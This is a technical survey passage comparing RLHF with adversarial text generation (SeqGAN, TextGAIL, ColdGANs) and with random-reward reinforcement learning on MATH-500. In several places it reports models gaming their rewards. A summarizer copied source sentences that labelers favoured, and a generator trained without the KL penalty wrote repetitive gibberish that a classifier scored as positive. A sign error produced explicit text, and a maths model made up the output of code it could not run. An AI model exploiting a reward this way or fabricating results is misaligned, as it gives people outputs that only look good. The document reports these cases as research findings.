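A reward model that changed 19 times did at least as well as a frozen one, so RLHF does not require a strictly frozen reward model. This is only weak evidence about GANs, however, because the online reward model changed differently from a discriminator. Twenty versions of the reward model covered two million outputs, whereas SeqGAN was stable when its discriminator was retrained after every generator update. More importantly, a person's preference for a text does not depend on how often the generator writes it, but an ideal discriminator's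 score does. The online reward model's updates were therefore new estimates of a fairly steady target, while a discriminator has to track a target that changes with the generator.

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended giving up online collection. It tied three processes together, so a bug in any one of them could ruin a run, and contractors had to answer so quickly that poor work often went unnoticed until training was over. They proposed collecting labels in large batches instead and keeping the reward model frozen between batches. Their reasons were engineering and quality control, as they had not run into the instability that plagued GANs.

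### How the summarizers learned to copy

Labelers preferred the online model's summaries to those of a supervised model 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news. They even preferred them to the human-written references, 96% and 84% of the time. The summaries scored this well because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

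Nobody had designed the model to copy. The researchers had told labelers to penalize information that was not in the source, but had not mentioned copying. By the researchers' count, only 6 of 30 of GPT-2's own summaries were accurate on each dataset, but the sentences it happened to copy were true. Labelers therefore tended to pick the copied text, the reward model learned to score it highly, and PPO made it more common. The copying model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which paraphrased but often mixed up names or events.

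Labelers also rejected the reference summaries, although OpenAI's researchers found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labelers wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies is much faster than checking whether it is good. A baseline called lead-3, which simply copies the first three sentences, narrowly beat even the trained model. Labelers and researchers chose the same best output out of four only about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers and 25% by chance.

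The optimization worked, and the model learned to produce what the labelers rewarded. The quality of those labels, however, depended on why the labelers preferred one output over another. In SeqGAN, by contrast, the training signal was too weak and erratic for the generator to follow.

### What happened without the KL penalty

To see what the KL penalty contributed, Ziegler and colleagues removed it from a run that used the Amazon review classifier as the reward. The generator then wrote strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with nearly the same output for every prompt. The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for entropy, which directly rewards variety, only produced different gibberish. Weakening the penalty instead of removing it had a more gradual effect. As the generator was allowed to move further from its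 starting model, its reward rose and its text became less natural.

A programming error accidentally tested the same point. It reversed the sign of the reward, but it also reversed a sign in the KL term, so the model was still penalized for straying from natural language. Overnight, the model learned to write what labelers had been told to rate lowest, and it answered every prompt with sexually explicit text. The KL penalty kept that text in fluent English.

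For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues deliberately had labelers judge only the style, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Much of the quality therefore came from pretraining, through the penalty. This makes pretraining and the KL penalty, two of the five explanations, hard to separate even in principle, because the penalty is only useful if the reference model is worth staying close to. In SeqGAN, the same penalty would have tied the generator to a small LSTM that produced poor text.

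### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the Reddit task and put most of their effort into the labels. They trained the contractors, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. On a sample of summary comparisons, labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

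The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons. The generators had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and began with supervised fine-tuning on Reddit users' own summaries. Each reward model was the same size as its generator and stayed frozen while the generator trained, with β set to 0.05. The researchers trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected by then.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 70%. Labelers tended to like longer summaries, and this model's were longer than the references. Correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. On a scale from 1 to 7, 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries got a perfect score, compared with 23% of the references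 and 20% of the supervised model's summaries.

Lowering the baseline's sampling temperature had erased the text GANs' apparent gains, but it would not have changed RLHF's advantage over the supervised baseline. Stiennon and colleagues already sampled from every model, including the supervised ones, at temperature 0, because that worked best.

The wholesale copying also disappeared. The 6.7-billion-parameter model overlapped with the source post slightly less than its supervised counterpart. The better labels may not explain this, because the new models were also larger and started from supervised fine-tuning. In the 2019 study, starting from supervised fine-tuning had by itself cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%.

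Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without further training the generator. It samples N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, people judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be about equally good. PPO seems to have been one way among others to get text that the reward model scores highly. The valuable part was the score, which is also where RLHF differs most from SeqGAN, since both used a policy gradient.

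The KL penalty was looser than one might expect. A reward gap of 1 means that a person would prefer the better summary about 73% of the time. With β at 0.05, the formula for the optimum implies that this gap should multiply the odds of the better summary by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The trained models ended 14 to 18 nats from their starting points. Short training probably also restrained them, since Ziegler and colleagues had found in 2019 that two million training samples left their generators well short of the calculated optimum. Some restraint was necessary, because pushing an earlier reward model too hard made the summaries worse.

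### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same recipe to a wide range of instructions, most of them prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for a supervised dataset of some 13,000 prompts. For another dataset of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs each. Each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs, so the dataset has roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train generators of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, because training was less stable with a 175-billion-parameter one. The KL coefficient was 0.02.

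Labelers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had not merely learned the quirks of one group.

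Part of the preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 came from its doing the task at all, so the result does not show that a small model wrote better than a large one. GPT-3 had learned to continue web text, and the likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, as if continuing a list of exercises, while InstructGPT began the story. The small model was also trained with a reward model more than four times its size.

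GPT-3 performed worst on its own, noticeably better with a good prompt, better still after supervised fine-tuning, and best after further training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. The two fine-tuning stages together used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60.

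The standard version of InstructGPT also mixes ordinary likelihood training on GPT-3's pretraining text into every update, a method not covered by the five explanations. Plain PPO had lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The added training corrected this better than raising β a hundredfold, to 2.0, which sharply reduced the reward without fully restoring the scores. The KL penalty may have protected other abilities poorly because it constrains the model only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The extra likelihood training made little difference to labelers' preferences, so it probably does not explain why people liked InstructGPT.

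### Five conditions at once

The table sets out the three studies side by side. The KL coefficients are not directly comparable, because the reward models used different scales.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 style, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Preference labels | 5,000 (style) or 60,000 (summaries) choices among four | 64,832 choices between two | Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs for 33,000 prompts |
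| Reward model | 774 million | Same size as the generator | 6 billion |
| Judge during training | Frozen offline, retrained 19 times online | Frozen | Frozen |
| KL coefficient β | Adjusted for style; 0.03 (Reddit) and 0.1 (news) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Main human verdict | Preferred to GPT-2 86% to 88% of the time (style) | Preferred to human references 61% and about 70% of the time | 1.3 billion preferred to the 175-billion GPT-3 |

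Except for the online runs, every column has preference labels, a frozen judge, a strong pretrained model, a KL penalty and a network at least hundreds of times the size of the text GANs. These parts had previously existed separately. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from earlier work on music and dialogue, and the method of learning from human comparisons from work on video games and simulated robots. They described their contribution as combining such methods with pretrained language models. Later studies kept the combination because each built on the one before.

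The side experiments narrow the possible explanations slightly. They show that the judge can change during training, that generators trained without a KL penalty can end up producing gibberish, and that human choices make a better reward than a classifier of product reviews. But no run in these studies kept the pretrained generator and the KL penalty while replacing the reward model with a discriminator, and none used preference labels to train a small network from random weights. Without such runs, all five explanations remain consistent with both InstructGPT's success and SeqGAN's failure.

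### A different standard of success

Researchers evaluated text GANs and RLHF differently. They tested whether a text GAN reproduced a body of text better than maximum likelihood did, using perplexity, the Fréchet distance or the probability under an oracle. For RLHF, they asked which answer people preferred. A text GAN gets a perfect score by matching the human text, but people comparing answers can prefer a model's answer to a human's.

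How much this matters depends on how good the human text is. One post in the 2019 Reddit data is a long, heartfelt account of what a singer's music means to the poster, and the reference summary reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A model trained by maximum likelihood and a perfect GAN would both learn to write summaries like that as often as Reddit users do. Stiennon and colleagues later filtered out the shortest summaries, so the references that their models beat were better than this one.

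Professionally written text was not much more reliable as a target for imitation. On the news data, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave the human references an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The researchers checked 20 cases in which the copied sentences had won by a wide margin and found that the labelers' reasons made sense. Thirteen of the references omitted a key point, often because they had been written for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitated these references perfectly would have scored lower than a program that copied the first three sentences. Laziness therefore does not fully explain why the labelers of 2019 preferred summaries copied from news articles. On Reddit posts, by contrast, the better-trained labelers gave copied sentences low scores.

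Likelihood and human preference also diverged during training. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, the loss on held-out examples started to worsen after one pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes anyway because people preferred the results. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labelers preferred the summary to which their 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model assigned the higher probability. This happened 62% of the time for pairs of summaries from a small supervised model, but 47% of the time, no better than chance, for pairs from the best RLHF model.

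Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF models scored slightly lower than their supervised models on ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with a reference, so RLHF might have looked like a mild failure by the older standard. The lower score is roughly what one would expect, because supervised training has already tuned the model to give the references high probability, and training it further on a different objective will usually lower that probability.

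Much of the reason RLHF succeeded where text GANs failed is that the two had different goals. Text GANs had to beat maximum likelihood at the task it directly optimizes, while RLHF pursued a goal for which maximum likelihood was never designed. RLHF therefore had room to improve on the supervised baseline and even to outperform people. This explanation also fits the argument of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues that a GAN for text is an indirect way of maximizing likelihood.

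But text GANs also did poorly when people judged their output directly. Semeniuta and colleagues' raters found no clear difference between the best GAN and the ordinary language model, and scored both well below real sentences. The GANs could have improved a great deal before human text became the limit, so a change of goal cannot explain why they barely did. Like SeqGAN's poetry test, the newer test also does not measure variety, which matters because RLHF tends to reduce it.

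The change of goal is also hard to separate from preference labels, since a model can only learn what people prefer if someone records it, but comparisons are only one way to record it. Labelers could have spent the same hours writing excellent summaries for supervised training. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required this, but it was too expensive. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) offers a small-scale substitute. It uses written human feedback to improve a model's summaries, then fine-tunes on the improved versions, with no policy gradient. With only 100 pieces of feedback, the resulting model's summaries beat human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 points. InstructGPT managed 35% against the same human summaries, which were evidently harder to beat than Reddit users' own. If better targets alone can do this much,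 some of what RLHF gained over imitation came from aiming at better text, which does not require a learned reward model.

A better goal is not enough to make the training work. The generator that produced "easily easily easily" started from a pretrained model and was trained on a reward for something people might want, rather than to reproduce a corpus. Without a KL penalty, it still produced nothing that anyone would prefer.

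## TextGAIL and ColdGANs: adversarial training with pretrained models, 2020

Two papers first posted in 2020 trained pretrained generators against a discriminator. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) used GPT-2, and *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) used T5 and BART. Both kept SeqGAN's real-versus-fake labels and its co-trained discriminator. In both papers, plain adversarial training made the generator worse, and the researchers had to change the training before it beat maximum likelihood, usually by a small margin. These results suggest that SeqGAN's weak initial generator was not the main reason it failed.

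### How TextGAIL works

Wu and colleagues suspected that earlier text GANs had failed because their discriminators gave unreliable rewards, so they used pretrained models for both networks. The generator is the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, about 350 times as many as SeqGAN. The discriminator is RoBERTa-base, a pretrained model of similar size that encodes text but does not generate it. Before the adversarial phase, they warm up the generator with likelihood training on part of the task data.

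The discriminator compares a human text and a generated text for the same prompt. It gives them scores s_h and s_g, and the reward for the generated text is

R = exp(s_g) / (exp(s_g) + exp(s_h)) = σ(s_g − s_h).

TextGAIL trains its discriminator with the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF, except that the human text always counts as the winner. Wu and colleagues chose it because an ordinary discriminator's loss flattens out quickly once the network can tell human from generated text. A shared prompt also makes the comparison more informative, because two endings to the same story differ mainly in how well they end it.

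TextGAIL replaces SeqGAN's REINFORCE with PPO, which makes several small updates from each batch. Once those updates have raised a well-rewarded text's probability by 20%, PPO's objective does not reward raising it further. Wu and colleagues write that this keeps the generator close to the pretrained model. But the limit resets with each batch, so the generator can still drift far from the pretrained model over many batches.

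TextGAIL has no KL penalty to prevent that drift and uses human examples instead. They make up 30% of each batch at the start, and their share then shrinks steadily. TextGAIL treats them as if the generator had written them and gives each one a constant reward of 2.0. It rescales the rewards of the generated texts around their average, so a human text normally counts as much better than a typical generated one. A policy gradient step with a constant positive reward raises the log-probability of the text, as maximum likelihood training does, so nearly a third of TextGAIL's early training is effectively likelihood training.

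### Which parts kept the training stable

Wu and colleagues tested TextGAIL with one part removed at a time on CommonGEN, a task in which the model writes a sentence using three given words, such as "field", "look" and "stand". In the table, BLEU-2 measures the overlap of words and word pairs with a human sentence, and Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs as a percentage of all word pairs in the output.

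| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU-2 (higher is better) | Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TextGAIL | 14.85 | 16.23 | 9.50 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.94 | 15.14 | 9.14 |
| Ordinary discriminator instead of a pairwise one | 17.26 | 13.72 | 8.40 |
| No PPO | 111.08 (diverged) | – | – |
| No human examples | 132.63 | – | – |
| SeqGAN with a pretrained generator | 140.42 (diverged) | – | – |

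SeqGAN's method failed even with a pretrained generator. Wu and colleagues think the cause was noisy gradients combined with the large number of weights to update. If so, a bigger generator is harder to train this way. TextGAIL needed both PPO and the human examples, since perplexity rose above 100 when either was removed.

Changing the discriminator raised perplexity much less, but it removed the advantage over maximum likelihood. GPT-2 trained by likelihood alone had a BLEU-2 score of 15.74. Full TextGAIL scored higher, but the version with an ordinary discriminator and the version without discriminator pretraining both scored lower. PPO and the human examples kept the training from breaking down, while the pairwise loss and the pretrained discriminator were needed to beat maximum likelihood.

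Wu and colleagues stopped training TextGAIL when it reached the likelihood model's perplexity, so its perplexity of 14.85 is not in itself evidence that it outperforms that model. The ablation also covers only one task and reports a single figure for each version.

### Human ratings

For each of four tasks, Wu and colleagues asked five crowdworkers to choose the better output in 100 pairs, each with one output from TextGAIL and one from GPT-2 trained by likelihood. Workers preferred TextGAIL on the two tasks with prompts. It won 59.6% of the judgments and lost 34.6% on CommonGEN, and it won 60.5% and lost 23.4% on ROCStories, where the model writes the last sentence of a short story. The rest were ties.

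On the two tasks without prompts, there was no significant difference. TextGAIL won 31.2% of comparisons and lost 27.6% on image captions, and won and lost 44.2% each on news sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest that workers may have found it hard to choose between two unrelated sentences. The discriminator had the same difficulty during training, because without a prompt its pairs had no subject in common. In a temperature sweep, the test of quality and diversity that Caccia and colleagues had introduced, TextGAIL did clearly better than likelihood training on captions but not on news.

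In one story, Ben passes his driving test and phones his father with the news, but his father has died in a car accident that day. The likelihood model's endings include "Ben was happy that his dad was alive." One of TextGAIL's is "It seems like too much to bear." This example was selected for the paper, and TextGAIL made mistakes too. For a story about a boy who starts a study group, it wrote the ending "He got an A on his study group."

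Excluding ties, TextGAIL won 63% of the judgments on CommonGEN and 72% on ROCStories. The largest InstructGPT won a similar 73% against a supervised model of its own size, although following a customer's instructions is far harder than writing one sentence of about ten words. People preferred TextGAIL's output even though its perplexity was about the same as that of the maximum likelihood model, which is evidence that a text GAN can do better than maximum likelihood.

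### What the discriminator learned

Wu and colleagues tested whether TextGAIL's discriminator had learned anything about quality from its real-versus-fake labels. They ran it, without further training, on the Story Cloze Test, where the task is to pick which of two story endings makes sense.

The discriminator chose the right ending 79.1% of the time. GPT-2, trained by likelihood on the same kind of stories, scored 69.6% when Wu and colleagues counted the ending it assigned higher probability as its choice. A RoBERTa model trained on labelled examples from the test reached 92.8%. Without pretraining, the discriminator scored 51.2%, about chance.

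Real-versus-fake labels can therefore carry some information about quality if the generated texts are fluent and the discriminator can detect their flaws. Bad grammar was probably enough to identify most of SeqGAN's sentences. GPT-2's endings are usually grammatical, so a discriminator has to rely more on whether they make sense, which requires the knowledge RoBERTa gained in pretraining.

Wu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a new RoBERTa classifier to tell each generator's output from human text. The classifier was right 94% of the time for the likelihood model, 77% for TextGAIL, and 95% for a TextGAIL generator whose discriminator had not been pretrained. TextGAIL's output may be easier to detect than the 77% suggests, because the classifier had the same design as the discriminator that the generator had been trained to fool.

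These labels are still a worse guide to quality than preference labels, because the discriminator learns to score the human-written ending higher even when the generated one is better.

### Why ColdGANs avoid unlikely words

Scialom and colleagues took the work by Ziegler and colleagues on human preferences as evidence that a text generator can do very well if the reward is good. But they called human judgment "obviously not a viable solution in practice" and tried instead to make a discriminator's reward good enough.

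Their main experiments used T5-small, with 60 million parameters, as both generator and discriminator. After training it by likelihood on each task, they tested how well a discriminator recognizes machine-written summaries sampled at temperature 0, at temperature 1 (ordinary sampling) and at infinite temperature, which makes every token equally likely. The table gives the average probability each discriminator assigned to a text being human-written.

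| Discriminator trained on | Human summaries | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 79% | 17% | 84% | 92% |
| Temperature 1 | 79% | 76% | 23% | 9% |
| All three kinds | 69% | 24% | 24% | 9% |

Each discriminator recognized the kind of text it had been trained on but could be badly wrong about other kinds. The one trained at temperature 0 rated random tokens as more human than real summaries.

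The second row is the important one for GANs, because SeqGAN and similar systems sample at temperature 1. Their discriminators are trained on few of the generator's most probable texts, and in this test such a discriminator scored those texts almost as highly as human ones. Those texts matter most in use, since summarizers usually output something close to their most probable text.

Ordinary sampling also makes the reward noisy. Each unlikely word has a small chance of being picked, but there are so many that a text of 20 tokens almost always contains at least one, and that single word can determine the reward for the whole text.

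During training, ColdGANs sample likely tokens more often, either by using a low temperature such as 0.2 or by nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step and samples from the rest. The best version mixed the two methods. The discriminator trains on text sampled the same way, so it becomes accurate on the kind of text it scores for the generator.

Cautious sampling would normally distort the policy gradient, because likely texts come up too often. Scialom and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each text's update by

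w(y) = π(y) / π_cautious(y),

the text's probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under cautious sampling. In the earlier example of three candidate words, a temperature of 0.5 cut the least likely word's probability from 10% to about 2%. That word turns up about a fifth as often, but counts 4.6 times as much when it does. For a given discriminator, the average update is the same as before. Any benefit has to come from less noise and from a discriminator that is more accurate where it matters. Very large weights would bring the noise back, so Scialom and colleagues cap them at 5 and add a correction term.

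### What ColdGANs gained

Scialom and colleagues tested ColdGANs on writing questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and on summarizing news articles. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-1 measure word overlap with a human-written reference.

| Model and training | Questions (BLEU-4) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 42.34 |
| T5-small, plain GAN at temperature 1 | 18.84 | 38.98 |
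| T5-small, ColdGAN at temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 42.58 |
| T5-small, ColdGAN with mixed sampling | 20.55 | 42.54 |
| BART, maximum likelihood | 22.68 | 44.16 |
| BART, ColdGAN with mixed sampling | 23.05 | 44.46 |

The plain GAN made the pretrained model worse on both tasks. Cautious sampling turned the loss into a gain, but a small one. Switching from T5-small to BART, which has 400 million parameters, raised the question score by about 3 points, whereas ColdGAN training raised it by 0.9 points for T5-small and 0.4 for BART. (BART's advantage is slightly inflated, because it also used a wider search when choosing its output.)

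A lower temperature can't explain T5-small's gains, though it could explain those of the early text GANs. At test time, both the ColdGAN and the likelihood model always output the most probable token, and temperature doesn't change which token that is. In generating news sentences without a prompt, the better ColdGANs also beat maximum likelihood at every level of diversity in a temperature sweep.

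Three professional English speakers rated BART's questions on a scale from 1 to 5. ColdGAN training raised fluency from 3.80 to 4.36, above the 3.66 for questions written by people. Ratings for answerability fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.01.

The gains looked even smaller in *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), a follow-up that used T5-small. The ColdGAN beat maximum likelihood by 0.4 BLEU points for questions and 0.1 for summaries. People's ratings of the two models' summaries did not differ significantly.

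### Stability took a lot of tuning

ColdGANs were also hard to tune. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *ColdGANs* (2020), reviewers split two against two over the paper, and the main criticism was the number of settings and tricks. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) reported that the method was still very unstable over long runs without a carefully designed learning-rate schedule.

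Lamprier and colleagues also found that stabilizing a plain GAN did not improve it beyond its starting point. They started from a T5-small model with a BLEU score of 16.5 on question writing, and adversarial training reduced the score to 9.4. One cause was that the reward was the discriminator's probability, so updates grew larger as the generator got better at fooling the discriminator. A learning-rate schedule tuned on validation data brought the score back to 16.2. Dividing each update by the average reward brought it to 16.5 without a schedule.

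The score rose above its starting point only when Lamprier and colleagues combined stable training with a different way of sampling texts for training. Nucleus sampling raised it to 17.5, and a tree search that used the discriminator to find promising texts raised it to 18.0. These results support the claim in *ColdGANs* that the choice of training samples matters a great deal.

### What a pretrained model could and could not fix

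A strong pretrained generator was not enough to make adversarial training work. SeqGAN's method diverged with GPT-2, and plain GANs made T5-small worse in two separate studies. Pretraining the generator may still have been necessary, but none of these experiments tested TextGAIL's or ColdGANs' improvements without it. There is more direct evidence that the discriminator needed pretraining, since TextGAIL lost its advantage when its discriminator was not pretrained.

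Preference labels and a fixed judge look less likely to be strict requirements. TextGAIL beat maximum likelihood in human ratings without any preference labels, and both methods trained stably with a judge that kept changing. However, ColdGANs updated the discriminator only once per pass through the data, far less often than SeqGAN did, so its generator had a fixed target for longer stretches.

The case for some kind of anchor is stronger. TextGAIL's human examples pull the generator toward human text, whereas a KL penalty pulls it toward its starting model. Like a KL penalty, though, they stop the generator from following the discriminator's errors, and training failed without them. InstructGPT similarly mixed ordinary likelihood training into PPO. ColdGANs had no anchor and relied on cautious sampling and a low learning rate.

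These results come from small models and mostly short texts. TextGAIL's generator was less than a tenth the size of the smallest InstructGPT, and the texts in its datasets averaged between 11 and 27 words. TextGAIL showed no clear gain on news, the longest of the four kinds of text, and Wu and colleagues suspect that longer texts make the discriminator's rewards less reliable. For questions, however, Scialom and colleagues found that ColdGANs' lead over likelihood training grew with length. TextGAIL also trained about 4.5 times more slowly than maximum likelihood, which made larger experiments harder. Later systems, including the one in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, applied co-trained pairwise judges to much larger models.

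Model size alone does not seem to remove the instability. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) applied TextGAIL's general approach to T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and added a KL penalty. The training worked only when it started from a model already trained by likelihood on the task. On a summarization task, they also had to mix in likelihood training to get good results.

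Text length was one source of trouble for Wulfmeier and colleagues, because their discriminator rewarded every token. If the rewards were positive, a longer text earned more in total, so the generator often wrote up to the maximum length and its summaries got worse. Negative rewards would have favoured stopping immediately. Updating the discriminator after every generator step did not prevent the length problem, but adding likelihood training helped. On T5, the adversarial method and a simpler one without a discriminator both did slightly better than maximum likelihood. On PaLM 2, a newer family of Google models, the researchers found the adversarial version "highly challenging to stabilize" and reported results only for the simpler method.

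## Constant and random rewards: how much the starting model contributes

Starting from a pretrained generator did not make plain adversarial training work, but pretraining could still account for most of RLHF's success. One way to measure its contribution is to keep the policy gradient and remove all information from the reward. Any remaining improvement cannot have come from the judge. Researchers have tried this with a constant reward in machine translation and with random rewards in mathematics.

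### A constant reward in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, took a German-English translation model already trained by maximum likelihood and trained it further with REINFORCE. They used BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, as the reward, and the model's BLEU score on test data rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

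This is odd, because updates cancel on average when every output earns the same reward. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 90% and token B 10%. Each draw of A raises A's logit by an amount proportional to 0.1, and each draw of B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.9. Since the model draws A nine times as often, the two effects balance over many draws. But a translation model rarely sees the same context more than a handful of times in training, so in most such contexts it never draws B, and A just becomes more likely.

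Choshen and colleagues named this the peakiness effect. In their translation model, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during training with the BLEU reward. This resembles lowering the temperature, and they proposed that it explains why Caccia and colleagues could match the apparent gains of text GANs with a lower temperature.

Sharpening only helps a model whose most likely tokens are already good. Choshen and colleagues' model ranked the correct token first in about two thirds of contexts. To study the other contexts, they simulated a single next-token choice from a vocabulary of 30,715, with a reward of 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens the model initially ranked highest and 0 for everything else. REINFORCE made the correct token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth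 place, its probability hardly moved in a million steps. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to improve a translation model only if the model was already nearly right.

If this held generally, RLHF would have little to offer, since a reward model could only reinforce what the starting model already tends to do. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the result was specific to the experimental setup. Choshen and colleagues had used the same text for likelihood training and reinforcement learning, which may have left the model little to learn from the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore compared a model already trained on the reinforcement learning data, a collection of translated talks, with one trained on a different corpus. The table gives their BLEU scores.

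| Further training | Model that knew the data | Model new to the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, plain policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, best policy gradient variant | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| BLEU reward, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the human translations | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training compares five sampled translations of each sentence, much as GRPO compares answers within a group. No reward made much difference on familiar data. On new data, an informative reward added up to 6.7 points. A constant reward added nothing there, even though it sharpened the model's distribution more than any other reward did, so sharpening alone cannot explain the gains from the BLEU reward.

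The starting model still mattered in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply. They expected all their methods to fail from random weights, because a random model would never produce a translation that earned any reward. Their best policy gradient variant also gained only half as much as likelihood training on the human translations.

### Random rewards in mathematics

The question arose again in 2025 with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the learned judge with a program that checks the final answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried five rewards, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, the set of 500 problems used to test it.

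| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but only for some models. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, although OLMo2 gained substantially from correct ones. Even the Qwen model's advantage mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data ended. Rewards for anything other than correct answers changed its score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

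Training with random rewards increased the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions that contained Python code from 65% to more than 90%. The model could not run the code, so it made up the output. Even so, before the training it solved 61% of the problems when it wrote code and 28% when it did not. Shao and colleagues got part of the same improvement without training. They made the model begin every solution with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, and its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by almost 22 points, because that model had no useful coding habit to bring out.

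### Three explanations for the random-reward gains

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model did so for any problem on a newer test. The researchers also generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards produced small, unstable gains, and rewarding only wrong answers made its performance collapse.

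Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the chat template, the fixed text wrapped around each question, considerably lowered the Qwen model's score before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the score to roughly what it would have been without the template.

The second explanation is clipping, the 20% limit that PPO and GRPO put on each increase in a token's probability. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach its limit of 102%, but a token at 50% reaches its limit at 60%. With random rewards, this asymmetry could favour whatever the model already does often, such as writing code. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by luck.

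Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result with the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't quite rule out clipping as an explanation, because under random rewards the rest of the update averages to zero, while a small correction that is always in the same direction can add up.

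Chen and colleagues preferred a third explanation, that strong models can tolerate random rewards better. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. In support, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. This is evidence that exposure to the test is not enough to produce a gain, but it does not rule out exposure as a cause, because Chen and colleagues also note signs of contamination in the improved model's ancestry.

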